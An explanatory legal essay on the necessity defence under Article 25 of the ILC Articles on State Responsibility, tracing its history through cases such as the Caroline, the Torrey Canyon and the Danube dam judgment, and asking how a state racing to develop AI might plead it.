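# The necessity defence in international law and the race to develop AI

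## What the necessity defence is and what an AI race would ask of it

Necessity is a defence in international law. A state that pleads it admits that it did not comply with an obligation, but argues that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The rule is Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Governments have relied on necessity, or on a similar argument, to defend a ban on seal hunting, a military intervention in the Congo, the abandonment of a dam project on the Danube and emergency measures in a financial crisis.

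A government might one day make the same plea about artificial intelligence, breaking an obligation in order to stay ahead of a rival and saying afterwards that it had no choice. This could happen in an AI race, a competition between states in which each speeds up its own AI development, or hinders the other's, to gain or keep superiority. By "no choice" the government could mean quite different things, for instance that the rival was about to attack or that the rival had cheated first. International law deals with an attack under self-defence and with cheating under countermeasures, which leaves necessity for cases where the rival has done nothing unlawful.

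Legal writing offers limited help in applying necessity to AI. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin calls state responsibility a relatively underexplored perspective even for military AI. The main authorities on necessity concern older disputes, so most claims about how the defence applies to an AI race must be inferred from them.

### From obligation to consequences

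The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains only the text of the Articles. Lawyers read it together with the Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which explains each article. The Articles deal with what happens once someone alleges that a state has broken an obligation. Neither document lists the obligations themselves, which come mostly from treaties and from customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law.

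A lawyer therefore starts with the obligation, which must have been in force for the state at the time of the act. Next comes attribution, the question whether the conduct was the state's own. Ministries, legislatures, courts and armed forces count as the state, and so does a private company when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In AI this will often matter, because private companies train most of the leading systems. If a company skips a safety test on its own initiative, the state has not skipped it. If a ministry orders the company to skip the test, the state has. (It is also possible that the state itself owed a duty to supervise the company and failed to do so. Omissions count as conduct too.)

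A state breaches an obligation if its conduct falls short of what the obligation requires, even if domestic law approves the conduct. A defence matters only if there is a breach. There are six defences, which lawyers call circumstances precluding wrongfulness: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. If none applies, the state is responsible. It must stop the conduct if it is continuing and make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

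A state therefore needs a defence only if it has breached an obligation. A government that spends heavily on AI, recruits its rival's engineers and rushes systems into use may be acting recklessly. But unless a rule of international law forbids its conduct, its reasons don't affect its legal responsibility. Which obligations a race could breach is a separate and large question.

A state that pleads necessity also concedes that it has not complied with its obligation. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, explained this in 1997 in a case between Hungary and Slovakia about a system of dams on the Danube. The Court said that even a successful plea would not have meant that Hungary had complied with its treaty. It would only have spared Hungary responsibility for not complying.

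The complaining state has to prove the breach. The International Law Commission explained that the burden of proof then shifts to the state relying on a defence, which is often the only one that knows all the relevant facts. This could be uncomfortable for a government racing to develop AI, because its best evidence about a rival's programme would probably come from intelligence that it does not want to show to a court.

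### The conditions in Article 25

The article opens with the words "Necessity may not be invoked by a State" and gives the exceptions after an "unless". The Commission chose the negative form to stress that the plea is exceptional and because it worried about abuse. It followed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which words its rule on fundamental changes of circumstances the same way. The Court said in 1997 that the conditions are cumulative, so a state that fails to meet any one of them cannot rely on the plea, and that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether it has met them.

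A plea of necessity must begin with an essential interest. The Commission declined to list such interests, since what is essential depends on all the circumstances. Past claims have concerned the environment, the existence of the state and the safety of civilians, and the interest may belong to the international community as well as to the state that acts. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas, outside any state's jurisdiction, because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the fur seals there. A lead in AI is harder to count as an essential interest because it is a means to something else. A government would presumably have to name the interest that the lead protects, such as its population's safety from attack, and show that losing the lead would endanger it. Commercial advantage looks like a weak candidate for such an interest.

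The danger to that interest has to be grave. The Ottoman Empire once blamed its desperate finances for paying a debt to Russia late. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal accepted that a state could in principle make such an argument, but called it "a manifest exaggeration" to claim that finding 6 million francs would have imperilled the Empire's existence.

The danger must also be imminent. This normally means close in time, although the Court in the Danube case accepted that a distant peril could count if it is certain and inevitable. In either case, the state must establish the peril objectively, and a fear that something might happen is not enough. The International Law Commission recognised that informed experts often disagree about environmental dangers or the safety of large structures. It accepted some uncertainty about the future, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly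 establishes the peril.

Forecasts about AI are hard to reconcile with this. A government might break an obligation because its analysts expect a rival to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) within five years. The analysts may have good evidence that the rival is trying, but to plead necessity the government would also need evidence that the rival will succeed and will then do it grave harm.

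Even if the peril is well established, the act must have been the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient, and the Commission counted cooperation with other states or through international organisations as an alternative. The plea also does not cover conduct that goes beyond what is strictly necessary. The requirement that there be no other way may be the hardest condition for a racing government to meet, since negotiation is nearly always available in theory. Its lawyers would reply that cooperation that does not work is not a way to protect the interest.

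Canada took roughly this position in 1995, when its officials seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas. A regional fisheries organisation had already adopted conservation measures for the fish stocks, but Canada considered them ineffective. Spain replied that the arrest violated the organisation's convention, to which Canada was a party. The International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on how badly cooperation must fail before a state may act alone.

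The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The Commission explained this as a kind of weighing, in which the interest the state relies on must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not just in the acting state's own view. The article's wording seems stricter, because it appears to rule out the plea whenever the act seriously impairs another state's essential interest, even if the act protected a more important one.

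The difference could matter in an AI race. A government might say that cutting corners on safety protected its own people from conquest, while exposing everybody to a somewhat greater risk of catastrophe. It would have at least an argument under the weighing approach, but under the literal reading it would lose as soon as a court regarded the added risk as a serious impairment.

Paragraph 2 of the article adds two bars that apply "in any case", however strong the rest of the plea is. The first covers obligations that exclude necessity, either expressly or because states designed them for situations of peril. Certain treaties on armed conflict exclude it. A treaty limiting AI could too, if its drafters meant it to hold precisely when a party feels threatened.

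The remaining bar is that a state cannot rely on an emergency it helped to bring about. According to the Commission, the contribution must be substantial, not incidental or peripheral. The bar is still wider than those for force majeure and distress, which apply only where the situation is "due" to the state's own conduct. It is an obvious problem for a government that has spent years accelerating a race and then pleads the dangers of that race.

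### Peremptory norms, and what happens afterwards

Under Article 26, no defence can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that allows no departure. In 2001 the Commission listed the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination. A state therefore could not excuse an act of aggression by citing fear of a rival's AI. Article 25 also has little to do with military force in general. The Commission wrote that it does not cover conduct that the primary obligations already regulate, and the law on the use of force has its own rules about when necessity counts.

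Under Article 27, the obligation remains in force even if the plea succeeds. The state need not perform it during the emergency, but must resume performance as the emergency recedes, even if it can at first perform only part of the obligation. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the Commission on the law of treaties in 1959, wrote that such non-performance "looks towards" a return to performance.

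The necessity defence is a poor fit for an AI race because it excuses a breach only temporarily. Unlike a flood or an oil spill, the fear that a rival may overtake has no natural end date, and a government that used its breach to build a decisive lead could not easily give that lead up. A court might well conclude that such a government wanted to be rid of the obligation for good. Necessity cannot end an obligation, and separate rules govern the termination of treaties.

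A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation. Article 27 leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss", and the Commission gave the good reason that a state could otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent one. The Commission did not specify when compensation is due or how much, leaving the state to settle both with those it had affected. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity justifies the act or merely excuses the state, which affects how natural a duty to pay would seem. Material loss is narrower than the damage for which a wrongdoer makes reparation. It might cover the cost of repairing computer networks after an AI accident abroad, but it seems much less likely to cover the loss of a strategic position.

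### How far the Articles bind

The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in December 2001 and commended them to governments, but left their future status undecided. They bind states only to the extent that they match customary law. The International Court of Justice has said that they do on necessity, which it called "a ground recognized by customary international law" in 1997.

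Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, regards Article 25 as "progressive development", a proposal for new law more than a record of existing law. He points out that the Court cited no authority for treating necessity as custom except the Commission's own draft. Four years later the Commission cited the Court in support of the final article, and in 2004 the Court applied the article as custom, again without analysing what states do. Sloane also doubts that the proposal is prudent, because the international system has no reliable equivalent of the legislatures and courts that keep necessity under control in national legal systems.

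The charge of circularity has some merit. The Commission itself summarised the older cases by saying that tribunals had accepted the plea in principle, "or at least not rejected" it. In 1990, the arbitral tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* case between New Zealand and France called the draft article "controversial".

Governments have not settled the status of the Articles either. They debated it again in October and November 2025 in the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee. According to the committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that negotiations would upset a careful balance. Speaking for the United States, Thornton (2025) said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that certain articles go beyond existing customary law, but did not say which.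 The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) describes the text as a mixture of codification and proposals, and notes that states still disagree about how much of it is each. The committee is due to return to the subject in 2028.

This doubt does little to help a government racing to develop AI. If Sloane is right that custom contains no general plea of necessity, the government can rely only on exceptions in the particular treaty or rule, and there may be none. In practice, it should expect tribunals to apply Article 25, since by Sloane's own account most have adopted it without much reflection.

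### Arguments that resemble necessity

Race arguments often borrow from the other defences, which have different requirements.

Self-defence requires an armed attack. If a state is bombing its neighbour's airfields, the neighbour may lawfully use force against the bombers, as long as that force is necessary and proportionate. A rival's progress in AI is not in itself an armed attack. A countermeasure requires an earlier breach by the other side. If one state turns away another's airliners in violation of an aviation agreement, the injured state may refuse landing rights in return until the first state complies, but it may not use force. The argument that "they are doing it too" can support a countermeasure only if the rival's conduct breaches an obligation owed to the state making the argument.

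Force majeure means that compliance was materially impossible. For example, Greece requisitioned a French company's lighthouse in 1915, enemy action destroyed it, and a tribunal refused the company's claim to have it restored. Competitive pressure only makes compliance harder, and the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal said that added difficulty or burden does not amount to force majeure.

Distress applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. Britain relied on it in 1975, saying that its naval vessels had entered Icelandic waters to shelter from severe weather. Iceland accused Britain of trying to provoke an incident but did not contest the rule. Distress would not cover a minister who fears for the whole population, because general emergencies fall under necessity.

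In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer made a moral argument that resembles the necessity defence. He argued that in a "supreme emergency", such as imminent defeat by Nazi Germany, a community may override even the ban on attacking civilians. His argument concerns the ethics of conduct in war and has no legal force.

### A checklist for the plea

A government that pleads necessity over AI would have to answer the following questions. The conditions are cumulative, so a wrong answer to any of questions 2 to 7 defeats the plea.

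1. Has the state breached an obligation at all? If not, it needs no defence.
2. Is the plea open for this obligation, or does the obligation arise under a peremptory norm or exclude necessity by its wording or purpose?
3. Which essential interest did the state act to protect?
4. Did the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establish a grave and imminent peril to that interest?
5. Was the act the only way, once one counts costlier lawful means and cooperation with other states, and did the state do no more than it had to?
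6. Did the act avoid serious harm to the essential interests of the states to which it owed the obligation, and of the international community as a whole?
7. Is the state free of any substantial contribution to the emergency?
8. If the plea succeeds, when must the state comply again, and whom should it compensate in the meantime?

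## The Caroline, Belgium in 1914 and the Torrey Canyon

Article 25 allows much less than governments used to claim. In the nineteenth century many people believed that states had fundamental rights, above all a right of self-preservation, which prevailed over the rights of other states. The International Law Commission traced the decline of this idea in a 1980 report. Jurists came to reject the right of self-preservation, and some replaced it with a "right of necessity". Most writers objected to this too, because a state that pleads necessity is only explaining why it failed to meet an obligation to another state, not claiming a right against it.

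Even in that period, lawyers limited the use of necessity. In 1832 Portugal seized British subjects' property, which a treaty protected, to feed troops putting down internal disturbances. A British law officer advised his government that Portugal could set the treaty aside if its safety or existence required it, but that the necessity "must be imminent and urgent".

### The Caroline, 1837

In 1837 the *Caroline*, a ship owned by American citizens, was carrying recruits and military supplies from the United States to rebels in British Canada. British forces crossed into United States territory and attacked and destroyed the ship. The United States, which was at peace with Britain, protested. Fox, the British minister in Washington, spoke of the "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation", and the lawyers the British government consulted called the raid "absolutely necessary as a measure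 of precaution".

Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain could justify a hostile act on the territory of a state at peace only by proving a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A precaution could hardly meet this standard, since a government that takes precautions normally has time to deliberate.

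The two governments closed the matter in 1842 with an exchange of letters. They agreed that a "strong overpowering necessity" could suspend the principle that states must respect each other's territory. Lord Ashburton, Britain's special envoy, added that the suspension must last only "for the shortest possible period" and stay within the narrowest limits that the necessity imposed. No international tribunal ruled on whether the raid met this test.

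Lawyers usually cite the *Caroline* for self-defence, and Webster used the word. The International Law Commission wrote that the incident "really involved the plea of necessity", and that the law on force had a quite different basis at the time. Its 1980 report helps to explain why. Self-defence is directed at a state that has attacked, and the United States had not attacked Canada. It suffered an incursion because some of its citizens had helped the rebels. Fox had little reason to separate self-defence from necessity in 1837, because no general ban on force existed. Such a ban exists today, and a state could not rely on Article 25 to justify breaching it.

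People also cite the *Caroline* to argue that a state may strike before an attack comes, which could appeal to a government worried about a rival's AI programme. But Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war whom Sloane quotes, pointed out that the raid was not anticipatory. The ship was already carrying men and materials across the Niagara River. A breakthrough that analysts expect in a rival's laboratory is much more remote.

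### Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914

In August 1914 Germany invaded neutral Luxembourg and Belgium to attack France. On 2 August its minister in Brussels had told the Belgian government in a note that Germany had reliable information about a planned French advance through Belgium. Two days later the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told parliament that Germany was acting in self-defence and that "necessity knows no law". He admitted in the same speech that the invasion violated international law, and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had reached its military goal.

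This looks quite like a modern plea of necessity. The chancellor conceded the breach, blamed an emergency and offered to make amends. The Commission nevertheless called the occupation "perhaps the classic case" of abuse, in a footnote that didn't analyse the example. The reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct.

Germany wanted to protect its strategic position in a war against France and Russia. German leaders may sincerely have thought that their country's survival depended on it, but Belgium gave them a better route for an offensive. They also judged the peril themselves and asked Belgium to take their information about French plans on trust. The harm fell on two countries that had threatened nobody. Necessity by its nature involves an innocent victim, which is a good reason for Article 25 to protect the injured state's own essential interests. An occupation plainly impairs those interests.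 The rule on contribution would also have barred Germany's plea, since Germany had declared war on France the day before the speech.

A government could make an argument with the same structure about AI without sending troops abroad. It might name its lead over a rival as the essential interest, rely on a secret assessment of the rival's progress, and skip safety measures in a way that exposes people in third countries to an accident. The comparison is imperfect because an invasion is certain to harm a neighbour, while unsafe AI development creates a risk of harm, and because a rival's superintelligence might endanger a state's survival. Still, a government that wanted to avoid the comparison could let outsiders examine its evidence and choose measures whose burden falls mainly on itself.

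### The Torrey Canyon, 1967

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto submerged rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, with 119,000 tons of crude oil on board. Nearly 30,000 tons leaked out within two days. The British government tried to disperse the oil with detergents, which achieved little, and then supported a salvage firm that was trying to refloat the ship. On 26 and 27 March the tanker broke into three pieces and another 30,000 tons escaped. The salvage firm gave up, and on 28 March Britain began bombing the wreck, burning nearly all the remaining oil.

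A ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, yet Britain gave no legal justification for destroying the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian ship. It stressed the extreme danger and said that it had decided to bomb only after all other means had failed. Neither the private parties concerned nor their governments protested, and nobody had objected earlier, when Britain was considering whether to destroy the ship against the owner's wishes.

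The International Law Commission concluded in 1980 that necessity would have made the bombing lawful even if the owner had tried to prevent it. That is a confident reading of an incident in which nobody argued about the law. Britain did not say whether it believed the law allowed the bombing, which makes the incident weak evidence of customary law. Other states' silence is also ambiguous, because the owner seemed to have abandoned the wreck. Sir Francis Vallat, the Commission's British member, thought that two separate defences might have covered the case, according to the *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980). The *Torrey Canyon* is therefore better evidence of what states will tolerate than of a legal rule.

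In 1969, states concluded a treaty that lets coastal states act on the high seas against serious oil pollution after an accident. The Commission thought that necessity would remain useful where no such treaty applied. It imagined a forest fire that straddles a border, where the neighbouring state lacks the time and means to fight it on its own side. The threatened state might then cross the border to put the fire out. The Commission added that a serious and imminent danger could suffice even if it was not inevitable.

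An AI accident already spreading through computer networks would resemble the tanker or the fire. Other governments could observe the damage, and the state in danger could try milder remedies first. Neither is possible with a rival's research programme. The danger lies in what the programme may produce, and other states may see only two governments competing.

Russia's sealing ban of 1893 resembles the *Torrey Canyon* case in some ways. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador that the hunting season was about to open and that the ban was provisional, and he offered to negotiate a permanent settlement with Britain. The dispute was still hostile, and Sloane notes that British vessels were seized. The Commission later saw several of the conditions for necessity in the minister's letter, including imminent danger, the lack of other means and the temporary nature of the justification.

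The governments concerned did not explain why they tolerated such acts more than the invasion of Belgium, so any explanation is an inference. Other countries could see the dangers and had their own reasons to want coasts and seals protected. The harm to others was also limited. Britain destroyed a ship that was already a wreck, and Russia restricted hunting in one area while offering to talk. Neither state gained a lasting military advantage from its act.

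A government racing to develop AI could copy the Russian offer, for example by proposing limits on AI at the moment it broke an obligation. This would support its claim to be acting in good faith, but it could also weaken its claim that it had no other option. Russia could answer that the season would open before any negotiation could finish. A government in the AI race would need a deadline that was equally easy to verify.

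### Drafting the rule, 1980 to 2001

Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, shaped the Commission's work on state responsibility from 1963 until he left in 1980. *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility* describes an "Ago revolution", in which the Commission confined itself to the general rules on responsibility and not the obligations themselves. Ago had already taken this approach in lectures at The Hague in 1939. His list of defences was less original. Gerald Fitzmaurice's 1959 list of "excuses" in treaty law was "an unacknowledged source", according to the United Nations' published record of a later meeting.

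Necessity was Article 33 of Ago's draft, and some of his colleagues had doubts about it. The Commission's chairman, C. W. Pinto, observed in June 1980 that most of the authorities in Ago's report spoke of necessity but had not felt obliged to base a decision on it. He also worried that the plea required comparing the interests of different states when states have no common scale of values. He said necessity was perhaps a "state of mind" and not a condition of things.

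The Soviet member, Nikolai Ushakov, thought it might be better to treat necessity as an extenuating circumstance. He feared that the victim of an act of necessity would respond with countermeasures, that the first state would react to those, and so on. Ago answered that these would not be real countermeasures, because a state with a good plea of necessity had done nothing wrongful. His answer is logically sound but assumes that the two states agree on whether the plea is good. Rivals in an AI race probably would not agree, so each could regard its own next step as the lawful one.

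Another member, Tsuruoka, wanted states to be able to take such disputes to a third party. In the General Assembly's debate that year, a delegate went further and called judicial settlement essential. The final Articles create no compulsory procedure of this kind.

Some suggestions made it into the text. Vallat proposed the negative wording that still opens the article. Pinto wanted the plea to fail if the state had "contributed to" the emergency, not only if it had "caused" it. Another member had recommended the same verb because it would cover states that failed to take steps to prevent the emergency. On that understanding, a government that did not start the AI race could still lose the plea if its failure to restrain the race contributed substantially to the emergency.

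The article the Commission provisionally adopted in 1980 is close to the present one, but it mentioned only the essential interests of the two states involved. The 2001 text added the essential interests of the international community, which a state may act to protect but must not seriously impair. A government that broke an obligation over AI could therefore argue that it was protecting humanity, but its critics could use the same article to argue that it had put humanity at risk.

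In 1990 the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal expressed doubt about the 1980 draft article on necessity. French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship of that name in a New Zealand harbour, and France had agreed to keep two of its officers on the Pacific island of Hao. It then removed them and failed to send them back. The tribunal wrote that the draft article "allegedly authorizes" a state to act unlawfully on grounds of necessity. France had relied on force majeure and distress, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether necessity was a valid defence. Its remark shows that the defence was still in doubt, but the remark became harder to rely on after the International Court of Justice accepted necessity as part of customary international law in 1997.

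The Commission completed its first reading of the whole draft in 1996 and then revised it. Tomka reported in *Statement of the Chairman of the Drafting Committee* that his committee had finished the second reading after 19 meetings in May, except for one small issue. The Commission adopted the Articles at its 2001 session, and Article 33 became Article 25.

### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

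A government that wanted a broader plea of necessity could point to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Sloane cites it early in his article on necessity.

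A government racing to develop AI could argue that if international law may permit even the use of nuclear weapons by a state about to perish, it must permit a lesser breach, such as ignoring a duty to test an AI system, by a state about to fall under the power of a rival's superintelligence.

This overlooks that the Court's paragraph concerns self-defence, which requires an armed attack, and the rules on what a state may do while defending itself. A state that acts within those rules does not need Article 25, because it has not breached them. The Court also declined to answer a question rather than giving any state permission, and its opinion is not binding.

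The 1912 arbitration over the Ottoman debt is a better authority for arguments based on a state's survival. Russia, the creditor, conceded that a state's duty to carry out a treaty may weaken if doing so would be "self-destructive", but the tribunal rejected the Ottoman plea on the facts.

The 1996 opinion may still be evidence of how judges behave. The Court avoided telling a state that it must obey the law even if it would perish, and another court might be just as reluctant. A government would first have to convince that court that the rival's AI threatened the state's existence, and that the government was not simply afraid of losing the race.

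## How the Danube dam case tested peril and alternatives

The leading judgment on necessity is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube and pleaded necessity, arguing that it had acted to prevent ecological harm. The Court rejected the plea, and later courts adopted its test for necessity.

### The treaty and Hungary's change of mind

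In September 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed the treaty to build a large hydroelectric dam at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a smaller one about 120 kilometres downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. They would share the costs and the electricity equally. Gabčíkovo was to run mainly in "peak mode", which meant holding the river back in a reservoir and releasing it through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. The Nagymaros dam would even out the resulting surges. Under the treaty, the works formed a "single and indivisible" system.

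Work started in 1978. On Hungary's initiative, the two states agreed in 1983 to postpone the project by four years, and then on 6 February 1989 to speed it up by 15 months. On 13 May 1989 the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros after intense criticism of the project at home. In July it also suspended preparations for closing the river at Dunakiliti, where another dam was to divert water into the Gabčíkovo canal, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros for good. By the spring of 1989 the Dunakiliti dam was 90 per cent complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85 per cent, but at Nagymaros little had been built except some dykes and a temporary barrier.

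Hungary defended all this as a "state of ecological necessity". At the upper site, it feared that groundwater levels would fall, the reservoir would stagnate, and the plants and animals of the river's wetlands would die out. It also argued that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream, reducing the quantity and quality of water from the riverbank wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Nagy (2022), a former counsel for Hungary, adds in *Buds to Blossom Later* that the bank filtered this water so well that it needed no treatment. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up, replied that Hungary was far too pessimistic and that engineers could remedy most of the problems.

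In October 1992, without waiting for a ruling, Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube on its own territory and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the Gabčíkovo canal. Slovakia later defended this on several grounds, including that it was a countermeasure. Ushakov had warned the Commission in 1980 that a plea of necessity could set off a chain of responses like this, and on the Danube each government regarded its own step as the lawful one.

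### What the plea conceded

Hungary first argued that it had suspended only some works, never the treaty itself. The Court disagreed, because the "indivisible" system could not exist without the Hungarian works. It added that by pleading necessity, Hungary had implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful. Hungary also accepted that it would owe its treaty partner compensation even if the plea succeeded.

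Slovakia objected that a state may stop performing a treaty only on grounds recognised by the law of treaties, which do not include necessity. The Court held that the law of treaties determines whether a treaty is still in force, while the law of state responsibility determines whether a state must answer for not performing it. Necessity can therefore excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but it cannot end the treaty. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia), Judgment* (Bekker, 1998) reports that the Court sided with Slovakia when Hungary also relied on necessity to justify ending the treaty in 1992.

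Both states accepted the Commission's 1980 draft article as the right test, so neither gave the judges a reason to examine whether states actually follow the rule. That probably helps explain why the Court declared the plea part of customary law with so little analysis, which is Sloane's complaint about the judgment.

A state is not the sole judge of its own necessity plea, so the judges examined for themselves what Hungary knew in 1989. Hungary could not establish necessity just by showing that its ministers sincerely feared for the river.

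Another state can hold a government to this rule only if some court has jurisdiction. Hungary applied to the Court on its own in October 1992 but admitted that the Court had no basis for jurisdiction, and Czechoslovakia took no action on the application. The case went ahead only because Hungary and Slovakia signed a special agreement in 1993. Rivals in an AI race might well refuse to sign one. Each government would then, in practice, judge its own plea, and others could only accept or reject its explanation.

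### Uncertainty and the missing peril

The Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for the natural environment was an essential interest. It agreed with the Commission that an interest can be essential even if the state's existence is not at stake. It also recalled its 1996 statement that the environment represents the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn".

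The peril was harder to prove. Hungary had to establish it "at the relevant point in time", and the Court said that imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". A distant peril could still count as imminent, but only if it was "certain and inevitable".

The judges applied this test to each site. At Nagymaros, Hungary predicted harm from the reservoir above the dam. The Court found this harm mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain, since it depended on how far the plants would run in peak mode and the two states had not yet settled the operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells seemed more serious and more pressing. However, digging for building materials before 1980 had already deepened the river in that area to the level the treaty required. Much of what Hungary feared from the dam had therefore already happened for a different reason.

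The damage predicted at Gabčíkovo would come mainly from slow natural processes. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences wrote that the environmental impacts "cannot be evaluated" on the existing data, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. The same month, Hungary's deputy prime minister told his Czechoslovak counterpart that the committee thought the risk unacceptable but could not say the harm was certain.

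The scientists wanted to stop and study because they didn't know enough, but the Court took their ignorance as a sign that nobody had established a peril. A government whose advisers admit what they don't know will therefore find it harder to plead necessity than one whose advisers exaggerate, unless the judges can recognise the exaggeration. Governments that rely on AI forecasts could face the same problem.

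Hungary and Slovakia submitted what the Court called "an impressive amount of scientific material". The judges also visited the river in April 1997, the Court's first site visit according to Bekker. Yet they said they did not need to decide whose science was better. Nagy asks how they could then conclude that the reservoir was not a grave peril. The best answer is probably that Hungary had to prove its plea, so the judges could find it unproven without accepting Slovakia's account. But Nagy is right that the Court never explained how it weighed the evidence.

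### Gravel, treated water and negotiations

The Court could have stopped there, but it also found that Hungary had other ways to protect itself. Even if the Nagymaros dam would have eroded the riverbed, Hungary could have regularly discharged gravel into the river below it. Hungary could also have treated river water to supply Budapest. Both sides acknowledged that treatment was possible, and the Court said its higher cost did not decide whether Hungary could plead necessity.

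At Gabčíkovo, the alternatives came partly from the project itself. The Dunakiliti dam stood on Hungarian territory, so Hungary could at least partially control how much water went into the canal and how much stayed in the old riverbed. The treaty also allowed either state to take more water than planned if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity, so Hungary had a lawful way to give the wetlands more water.

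This is a demanding standard for a state pleading necessity. The Court did not ask whether gravel and water treatment would have protected Budapest as well as cancelling the dam would have, and it counted partial control as a means of responding. It also did not say how expensive an alternative can be before it no longer counts as available. Nagy calls the cost of water treatment prohibitive, but the judges seem to have thought Hungary could pay it. Suppose a government skipped a safety test that a treaty required because the test would have delayed its AI programme by six months. By analogy, a court would ask whether the government could have hired more testers or accepted the delay before it considered how much the government disliked those options.

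Negotiation was also a real possibility in 1989. On 30 October, three days after Hungary decided to abandon Nagymaros, Czechoslovakia offered to negotiate technical and ecological guarantees and to limit or even exclude peak-mode operation. It also offered 15 more months for Nagymaros, so that Hungary could study the ecological issues. In return, it wanted Hungary to start preparing to close the river at Dunakiliti.

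The Court said only that the talks "might have led" to a review of the project, so a state apparently cannot plead necessity while negotiations have a reasonable prospect of success. The offer on peak mode addressed the core of Hungary's complaint, since most of the dangers Hungary described depended on that way of running the plant. This makes the ruling less harsh than it may seem, given that the prime ministers had met in May, July and October without result. A government that pleaded necessity in an AI race would likewise need a record of what it had proposed and how its rival had answered. A flat refusal from the rival would help the government's case much more than an offer whose terms it disliked.

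### Hungary's own contribution

The Court said that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission" to bring it about. The judges noted that Hungary signed the treaty after both countries had carried out many studies, so it presumably knew what was known at the time. Hungary then asked to slow the work in 1983, mainly for economic reasons, and to speed it up in 1989, just before stopping it. The Court recognised that Hungary's profound political changes that year could have made it harder to co-ordinate different views, but it still rejected the plea.

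The Court's reasoning is thin here. It did not say which of Hungary's acts or omissions had contributed to the danger, and a request to build a dam faster does not itself damage a river. The Court presumably meant that Hungary had agreed to the project it later called a peril and had left its doubts unexamined for years. On that view, almost any state that pleads necessity for breaking its own treaty has contributed to its predicament by signing. The Commission later required the contribution to be substantial, which makes the limit on the defence more reasonable. That limit would still exclude a government that had urged everyone to build AI faster and then broke an obligation because AI was advancing too fast.

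The Court rejected Hungary's plea on several grounds, so it did not consider whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. The International Law Commission later cited this part of the judgment as affirming that one must take the other state's interests into account. That is a generous reading, since the Court named the condition but did not apply it. The case therefore gives no example of how judges would weigh one state's safety against another's.

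The Court also did not decide Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia had contributed to the emergency by breaking its own duties to protect water and nature. A ruling on this point would have helped in applying the necessity defence to an AI race, where each side can plausibly say that the other's conduct created the danger.

### Dangers that are uncertain but irreversible

The Commission's 2001 commentary softens the Court's test a little by accepting some uncertainty, provided the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A court should therefore not condemn a state because of facts that scientists discovered later. The commentary also makes it easier to distinguish doubt about whether a danger exists from doubt about how it will turn out. Engineers who find a deep crack in a dam above a town may not know whether the dam will fail this month, but they know the danger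 exists. Hungary's scientists had found no evidence that definite.

It is less clear whether this allowance covers distant dangers. The commentary quotes the "certain and inevitable" formula with approval and does not explain how the two passages fit together. On a cautious reading, the allowance covers uncertainty about the details of a danger whose existence is established, but a state acting against a danger decades away must still show that it is bound to happen.

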